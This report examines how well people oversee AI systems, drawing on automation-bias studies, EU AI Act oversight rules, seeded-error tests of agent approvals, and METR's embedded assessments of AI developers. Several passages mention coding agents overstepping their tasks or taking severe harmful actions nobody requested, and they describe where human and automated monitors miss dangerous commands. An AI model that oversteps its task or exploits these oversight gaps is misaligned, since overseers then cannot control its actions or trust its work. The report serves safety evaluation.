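The 39% detection rate can't be generalized to everyone who supervises coding agents, because it depends heavily on the study's six defects and because two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, far more than most software engineers would tolerate. The study also had no condition without the agent and doesn't report how often participants broke correct code, so readers can't calculate d′. The breakdown by stage is more likely to apply elsewhere, because it shows what people did rather than how hard the defects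 were.

### Over-reliance among professionals

Over-reliance, or automation bias, is the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. An influential 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen examined it in criminal justice by asking online workers to predict whether defendants released before trial would fail to appear or be arrested again. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. The score also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. Gaube and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that human oversight can add errors and biases of its own.

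Online workers have little reason to try hard, and they aren't judges. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that such differences affect over-reliance. Nine of the studies it collected reported over-reliance. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found over-reliance in similar conditions found much less of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of responses from the American public showed over-reliance, compared with 3.9% from cadets at the West Point military academy. The test counted cases where people switched from their first answer to a wrong one that the advice suggested. It didn't measure whether they would miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, which is the other way over-reliance causes harm.

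Larger studies of professionals are less reassuring. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed the recommendations about 55% of the time, whether they came from a system designed to be fair or from a generic system that discriminated.

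Participants often overrode the AI, so they weren't rubber-stamping it, but they overrode the fair system as often as the discriminatory one. If an override counts as a flag, their detection rate for a discriminatory system equalled their false alarm rate for a fair one, and d′ was roughly zero. According to the European Commission's account, participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have lacked the motivation to correct discrimination rather than the ability to see it. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that using the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't remove it, so fixing the model worked better here than relying on someone to catch its faults.

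In an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, as described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. These results show that people who can usually do a task without help may fail at it when a trusted system gives the wrong answer. The figures don't describe clinical practice, however, because most hospitals would quickly stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

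### Whether the usual remedies work

#### Explanations

Overseers who can see an AI's reasons might notice when those reasons are bad. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

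Showing physicians the model's step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The diagnosis alone added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their data on wrong advice give that conclusion little support. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model 30% of the time. Those who saw a diagnosis with only a brief text did so 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the text was correct. The reasoning didn't make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so part of the gain may have come from better advice. The gain remained in an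 analysis that adjusted for this, but disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

The list did worst. When the model's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer 63% to 80% of the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise finds that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Explanations can improve decisions overall, but a company shouldn't count them as a safeguard against faults until it has tested them on faulty outputs.

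#### Training

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They assessed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions had none.

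All the physicians had done the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. They might have done even worse without it. But the training clearly wasn't enough, and measuring its effect would require assigning it at random.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help reviewers more than familiarity with AI. In the coding experiment, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Very experienced radiologists also resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, although they still got more than half of those cases wrong. If AI does the work that used to give people this experience, the next generation of overseers may be worse at catching its mistakes.

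#### Forced checks

A forced check makes people think before they can accept an AI's output, for instance by having them record their own answer first. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that these checks reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but that people liked the most effective ones least. If an employer adopts these checks, staff will probably look for ways round them.

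The check also has to make the reviewer use judgement. Everyone in the coding experiment had to run the automated checks, and some took a pass as proof that the code was right. One participant said this outright, despite the warning that the checks were basic. A compulsory tick box would probably do no better.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A sensible design would therefore require effort before the overseer accepts an output and make it easy to reject one. Many workplaces do the opposite, letting reviewers approve with one click but requiring them to fill in a form to object.

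#### Second reviewers

Two reviewers can help a great deal if they make their mistakes independently. The effect depends on how the organisation combines their verdicts. With 10 faults in 10,000 items, and reviewers who each catch 80% and wrongly flag 5%, the expected results are:

| Rule | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
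| Either reviewer can stop an item | 9.6 | about 970 | 1.0% |
| Both must agree to stop it | 6.4 | about 25 | 20% |

Two people with the same training will often miss the same fault in a convincing output, and each may relax because the other is there. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk of diffused responsibility when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two formally appointed overseers. In aviation, Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that two-person crews made about as many automation-related errors as people working alone.

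A second reviewer who looks at different evidence is more promising. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person and several AI agents through three physics experiments. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. For one group of agents, the person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the recorded errors in the three experiments. These figures aren't detection rates, because nobody had seeded errors and the records can't include errors that everyone missed. Researchers would have to seed errors and compare the pair with each reviewer alone to find out whether a second reviewer is worth adding.

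### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require human oversight in many of the settings that these experiments cover. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column shows how an experiment could test each one.

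| What overseers must be able to do | What an experiment could measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Detection and false alarm rates for each kind of seeded error |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Accuracy when the AI is wrong, compared with accuracy without the AI |
| Interpret its output correctly | How often overseers can say what a score or warning means |
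| Decide not to use its output, or override it | Share of detected faults they correct, and share of sound outputs they spoil |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Time from a simulated malfunction to a safe halt |

An extra rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Either person can therefore block a false match, but the second adds less protection if they already know the first one's verdict.

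Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a recruiting system sold in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

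The article sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require an experiment. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect methods of showing compliance to range from checklists to empirical tests. A checklist might cover whether overseers have learned about over-reliance and whether the system has a stop button. It takes little effort to complete, but the physicians in Pakistan would probably have passed the item on training. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness of over-reliance rather than regulate the risk itself.

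A convincing test of the recruiting system would use the company's own recruiters and compare three conditions: the AI alone, the recruiters alone, and the recruiters with the AI. The company would write down the required results before the test began. Expected harm should be lower when the recruiters work with the AI than when the AI works alone, even after counting the harm from sound rankings the recruiters make worse. When the AI is wrong, recruiters who see its advice should do no worse than those who don't. For the most serious faults, the company might also require a miss rate below 10%. Catching all of 30 seeded errors would be just enough to support that claim with 95% confidence. If the recruiters missed one, the test would need about 46 seeded errors to support it.

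Testing whether reviewers catch discrimination requires a different kind of seeded error, because a single rejected applicant rarely reveals it. Researchers can create pairs of applications that differ only in a trait such as the applicant's gender, give them to different recruiters, and compare the outcomes across many pairs. The European Commission's experiment suggests that a company shouldn't assume its recruiters will pass such a test.

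Langer and colleagues accept that such tests take money and expertise that small businesses often lack, and that results from one setting may not transfer to another. They suggest using a checklist first and running an experiment only if the checklist leaves doubt. That seems too lenient for a system that ranks thousands of applicants, since a checklist may raise no doubts about a reviewer who catches nothing. The cost would be shared more fairly if the provider built and validated a common set of seeded errors, and each customer used it to test a smaller number of its own staff. Customers would need to repeat the test after a major system update or a large change in staff.

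## Measuring oversight in everyday work

People who know a researcher is watching often check more carefully than usual, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. They may want to look competent, and they have reason to suspect a planted fault, like the participant in the coding experiment who began looking for traps. They also usually have only one task, with no colleague waiting for the result. But a paid participant has little to lose if an agent deletes somebody else's code, so they may approve a command that would worry them at work.

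Researchers can study everyday oversight by interviewing people and watching them work, analysing work logs, or planting errors in live work at unpredictable times. Most evidence so far comes from software engineers who supervise coding agents.

### Interviews and observation

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software engineers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, without defining oversight.

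Much of the oversight took place before the agent started. The engineers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, then agreed a plan with it and split the task into small pieces. They talked most about checking the finished code. They rarely watched the agent as it worked, perhaps because it finished small tasks so quickly. A company that relies on someone stopping the agent partway through would need its engineers to watch the agent more often than these did.

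They also used four shortcuts when checking finished work:

- They treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One engineer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

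Each shortcut suggests a kind of fault that could get through, such as a departure from the plan or a bug that the tests don't cover, so interviews are a good source of ideas for seeded errors. But they can't show how often people use a shortcut or how many faults it lets through. Twelve of the 17 engineers also worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and may have been reluctant to admit carelessness to colleagues.

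Surveys reach more people, but the answers depend heavily on the question. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and asked separately about the code an agent writes and the actions it takes, such as running commands or reading files. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the survey had asked only about code, the first group would have looked like careful overseers. The researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, most of them because people had completed the survey too quickly.

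Self-reports can differ even within one study. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), almost half of 18 interviewees said they understood their agent's behaviour only partly or not at all, while 73% of 115 survey respondents said they fully understood it. Of the respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the 33.6% figure is probably too low.

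Observation avoids some of these problems. A researcher can sit with an engineer for several days and discard the notes from the first day, when the engineer is most aware of being watched. If that isn't possible, the researcher can ask the engineer to open their last five approvals and explain each one. People find it harder to give an idealised account of a particular command they approved yesterday than of their general habits.

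### What work logs can hide

Coding tools and code repositories record decisions whether or not anyone plans to study them. If researchers analyse records from before the study began, the study can't have changed how people behaved. Four measures are common:

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Share approved | Approvals divided by all requests that reached a person | Dangerous requests that the person approved, and actions that needed no approval |
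| Time per review | Time from opening an item to deciding on it | Whether the person was reading or had left the desk |
| Interruptions | Share of turns in which the user stops the agent | Whether the agent was working well or nobody was watching |
| Later reversals | Share of accepted changes that someone later undoes | Faults that nobody noticed, or that someone fixed in another way |

An approval rate of 99% fits both a reliable agent and an inattentive reviewer. Suppose a reviewer rejects 10 of 1,000 requests. If those were the only dangerous ones, the reviewer caught everything. If there were 100 dangerous requests, the reviewer caught at most 10% of them. The relationship is:

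share rejected = p × D + (1 − p) × F

Here p is the prevalence of faulty requests, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate. The log records only the share of requests rejected, which isn't enough to determine p, D or F.

Figures from two AI developers show that the approval rate is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches dangerous actions. OpenAI uses a separate AI agent to review actions that would take its coding agent outside a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved about 99% of such requests in real use. In tests with artificial examples, it rejected 90.3% of actions in which an agent had dangerously overstepped its task. People using Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default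 in Claude Code* (2026). Yet when Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a study of paid testers, only 13.6% of them rejected it. The two companies used different tests, so the detection rates aren't directly comparable, but the higher approval rate clearly doesn't imply the worse reviewer.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But this doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than commands. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they prefer another approach.

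#### Actions that nobody had to approve

The 97% covers only the requests that reached a person. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used an automated check by default. Approval rates from before and after that change therefore cover different sets of requests, so a difference between them may not mean that users became more or less attentive.

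Experienced users let the agent run without any manual approval more often than new users, who do so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They may have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

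Anthropic also compared outcomes in sessions that its safety system had flagged. Severe harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weak evidence that the check prevents harm, because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions aren't a random sample.

An AI developer's logs also end too early to measure later reversals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions but couldn't determine whether people later used the code or threw it away. An employer's code repository can provide some of this missing data.

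#### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double their completed code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what followed, using records of 802 programmers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average programmer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of proposed changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

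| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code. If the total number of changes tripled while the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers were spreading a fixed amount of attention over more work. But they may have read some changes carefully before approving them without comment, and the log doesn't show which ones.

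The share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, since reversals miss many defects and do not measure how hard the code will be to maintain. Automated review may also have caught faults that people used to catch. The company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so results may differ elsewhere. However, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a similar problem across organisations, where the volume of code leads to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

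Averages across many contributors can also mislead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most rather than how reviewers treat AI code. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. Because their rate was already low, comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate the effect of the agents.

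### Seeded errors in live work

Airports have planted errors in live work for decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing software that adds fictional images of guns and other threats to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected images, probably because some of the images are unrealistically easy. Those who did better on the images also did better on the covert tests, so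 the images measure a relevant skill. An organisation can therefore use seeded errors to compare teams or follow a trend, but shouldn't assume that a score of 90% means its staff catch 90% of real faults.

Anthropic's test of permission requests used the same idea in a staged job. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely explanation, though people who had seen many requests may also have been working faster from the start.

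The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the result to justify making that check the default, so it had a commercial interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a stream of routine requests, but it is a poor estimate of how much engineers would miss when protecting their own company's data.

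#### Consent

As in the manufacturer's experiment, staff should know that tests will appear, but not when. Airport screeners know that the software is monitoring them, but the test still works because they can't predict which bag will contain a test image. Once tests are permanent, knowing about them is also part of the normal job.

An individual screener's score means little until that person has been tested on many images. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory training. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images per screener in a half-year, and more as the average score rose, because near-perfect scores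 differ too little to tell people apart.

#### Removing the error

The safest way to keep a missed error harmless is to change only what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did. Approving the dangerous text then never runs a dangerous command. At airports, the software immediately shows the screener whether a suspected item was a projected image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the image, because the bag might also contain a real threat.

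Faulty code planted to test a reviewer is harder to contain, since a colleague may copy it or build on it before the test ends. The organisation should put the seeded change in a separate copy of the software, block it from release automatically, and tell the reviewer it was a test as soon as they decide. Someone outside the team should keep a list of every seeded error and confirm that each one has been removed. The reviewer then needs to check the genuine change again from the start.

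#### Frequency

Airports typically add images of threats to between 1% and 4% of bags. At a rate of 2%, an engineer who reviews 200 requests a month would see four seeded errors a month and need more than two years to reach 100. A team of 25 such engineers would reach 100 in a month, so the method is much better for measuring teams than individuals.

Frequent tests also change how often people catch faults. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, adding dangerous test requests until they make up 2% of the total makes dangerous requests about 21 times as common, and people notice common faults more readily. A month of tests will therefore probably overstate the share of faults the team catches after the tests end. A permanent programme avoids this problem because the higher prevalence becomes part of everyday work. It may also improve detection, which is one reason airports use it. But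 screeners may come to assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it added no test image, so airports still need covert tests.

#### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a team catches all of 60 seeded errors. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)⁶⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

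m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A perfect score on 60 seeded errors still allows a true miss rate of up to about 5%. If the agent makes 400 dangerous errors a year, the team could be missing 20 of them. A team that misses 2% of errors would get a perfect score about 30% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 seeded errors without a miss. A single miss among the 60 raises the limit to nearly 8%. The calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to spot as the seeded ones.

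### When the methods disagree

If engineers say in interviews that they read every request but miss most of the seeded errors in a test, the test result is better evidence of what they catch. The interviews are still useful for finding out why they miss errors. The engineers may have too many requests to read, or may read them carefully without understanding the commands.

A team's logs may show that it approves requests within seconds, even though it catches nearly all the seeded errors. The team may be skilled, or the errors may be too easy to recognise. The researcher should plant harder ones, based on faults that reached customers, and see whether the score falls. If reversals or incidents keep rising despite good scores, the seeded errors probably don't resemble the faults that matter.

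Interview evidence should sometimes take precedence over results from both of the other methods. If an engineer says that the team switches off permission requests when a deadline is close, a high detection rate on the remaining requests is falsely reassuring. The researcher should look for those sessions in the logs and count the actions in them as unreviewed.

Evaluators can then combine logs and seeded errors to estimate the share of all faults that human review catches. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 68% of changes. If they caught 80% of the faults in those changes, and faults were equally common in the other changes, human review would catch 0.68 × 0.80, or about 54%, of all faults.

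## Assessing an AI developer from the inside

Researchers need a company's permission to study its work logs or plant errors in its live work. They also need inside access to get most evidence about how AI developers control their models. For example, Carlucci and colleagues couldn't tell from published frameworks who has the authority to pause a model, but someone inside the company could probably find out in an afternoon.

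An embedded assessment is a study by outsiders who work inside an AI developer with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such programmes in late 2026, although critics dispute how close the access in OpenAI's programme is to that of staff. Both programmes involve METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models.

### What public documents leave out

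Some organisations grade AI developers on their public documents. This is cheap and lets them compare every company, including those that refuse to admit assessors. But two companies with the same written policy will get the same grade even if only one company's staff follow it. A company can also improve its grade by publishing more, without changing what its staff do.

An assessor inside the company can find out how staff use and supervise models, whether they follow the written rules, who can stop a training run, and what managers knew at the time of a decision. OpenAI's plans rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company wants outsiders to check whether its teams followed the conditions in a safety case, as well as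 whether the evidence supports it.

A company's public statements can leave out small but important details of what it knows. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the boost that AI gave to its research as significant but short of a doubling. METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a factor of just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public description was consistent with all this but did not show how close the company's estimate was to a doubling.

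Sometimes the company doesn't know about a safety problem either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its safety classifiers for eleven months and revised an earlier risk rating after finding it. Anyone grading the company from its documents before then would have relied on the old rating. An embedded assessor might have found the gap by testing the classifier, but not by interviewing staff, who didn't know about it.

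### How an assessment proceeds

The assessor and the company first agree on the scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The exercise covered the risks from AI agents used inside each company, so METR assessed companies rather than individual models. A narrower question is easier to answer. For example, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining whether a company's own agents could cause serious harm without being caught. An assessor can use that question to work out which monitoring records to request.

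The assessors and the company should agree on written terms before work starts. The terms need to cover what the assessors can see, whom they can talk to, who pays, what the company can remove from the report and how long it can delay publication. Assessors also need the right to tell readers what the company refused to show them. Without it, readers can't distinguish a company with no problems from one that hid its problems from the assessors.

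Assessors then read documents such as policies, incident records and risk assessments. They learn more if they can see what the company plans to redact. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the redactions affected the argument.

Private interviews can reveal where a company's practice differs from its documented procedures. A good method is to ask several people the same factual question separately. If three engineers disagree about who could stop a training run at midnight on a Sunday, the company has a problem, regardless of its written policy. Assessors should interview junior staff without their managers, because a junior employee may have good reason not to mention a skipped check in front of the person who skipped it.

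Interviews also produce explanations that assessors can check against other evidence. In METR's study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR could check both accounts against its data on headcount and AI use.

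The assessor should choose which records to inspect, because managers will naturally pick well-documented examples. Suppose the rules require a safety review before staff can use a new model internally. The assessor gets the full list of models from the computer system that runs them, picks some at random and looks for a dated review of each. A review written a week after staff began using the model means that they broke the rule.

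The assessors then write a draft, which the company checks for errors and confidential information and can redact before publication. In the four-company pilot, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. With this order, each company gets a full account of its faults even if the public sees only part of it.

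### Staff surveys

A survey reaches far more people than interviews, but it is easy to write one that produces a comforting answer. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

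One problem was the small sample. If none of 20 staff say that a model can do a researcher's job, up to 14% of all staff might still think so, by the same calculation that applies to a clean record on seeded errors. Those staff may also be the ones who use the model most, so their opinions would matter most.

METR also wanted more detailed answer options and a different framing. If a survey asks whether a model could replace a junior researcher, someone whose work now takes half the time would answer "no", and so would someone who never uses the model. Asking how long a recent task took, and how long it would have taken without the model, would separate these two people. Their answers might still be unreliable, since METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR similarly criticised the wider argument for overlooking that AI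 could speed up research substantially well before it automates all of it.

Finally, Anthropic's summary counted a missing answer to one question as a negative one, which made the result look more reassuring than it was. Such an error can matter in a small survey. People may skip a question because they are unsure, so a summary should report missing answers separately.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it relied on later evidence, including its own tests of the model, rather than on the survey. METR would probably have disagreed on the basis of Anthropic's original evidence alone. Outsiders would have found this hard to judge because the company's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

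Even a large, carefully worded survey of how much AI speeds up staff's work may not measure how much faster the models are improving. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff used emoji to vote on how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work. The average for October 2026 was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

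Both figures could be right, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows with a simple model. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the study. She assumes that research progress depends equally on researchers' labour, L, and the computing power available for experiments, E:

R = L^½ × E^½

If E is unchanged, doubling R requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Cotra estimates that software research would have to go two to three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast overall, because the growth in computing power for training has not sped up. That would require four to nine times as much labour, which she raises to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find.

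But the result depends heavily on the exponents. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 and computing power 0.3, the range would be only about 2.7 to 4.8, and the staff's figure of 12 would look like an exaggeration. The poll can't show which exponents are right, because it measures how fast people feel they are working. An experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still wait days for a computer.

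### Two METR reviews of Anthropic

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's work in autumn 2026 show how much difference access makes.

The first review, published on 20 October, covered the section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend where a lot is at stake. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Its argument included the claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

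With that access, reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning and claims that go beyond the evidence described. They can't check whether the evidence is described correctly, or whether the company left out a test that went badly. For example, Anthropic's report has an appendix on how it monitors internal use of its models, but readers can't tell from it how quickly anyone responds to the alerts.

The second review drew on much more evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use. They relied on Anthropic's scores because they didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic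 could also decline individual requests.

| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, a private risk report and staff interviews |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto publication and redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
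| What METR itself didn't see | Everything outside the report | The unreleased models in use, and anything Anthropic declined to provide |

The October review had no redactions, but METR had seen so little that there was less to remove. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's transparency, since a company could reduce it to zero by showing assessors nothing confidential.

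#### What the November assessment found

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the real figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all AI developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

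METR thought AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. However, it thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

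The threshold matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of progress, plausibly due to AI, as a sign of greater danger. Cotra reads the November findings as showing that the company has crossed it. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The published estimates can't settle whether it has, because reasonable methods give results both above and below a doubling.

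#### What stayed hidden

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

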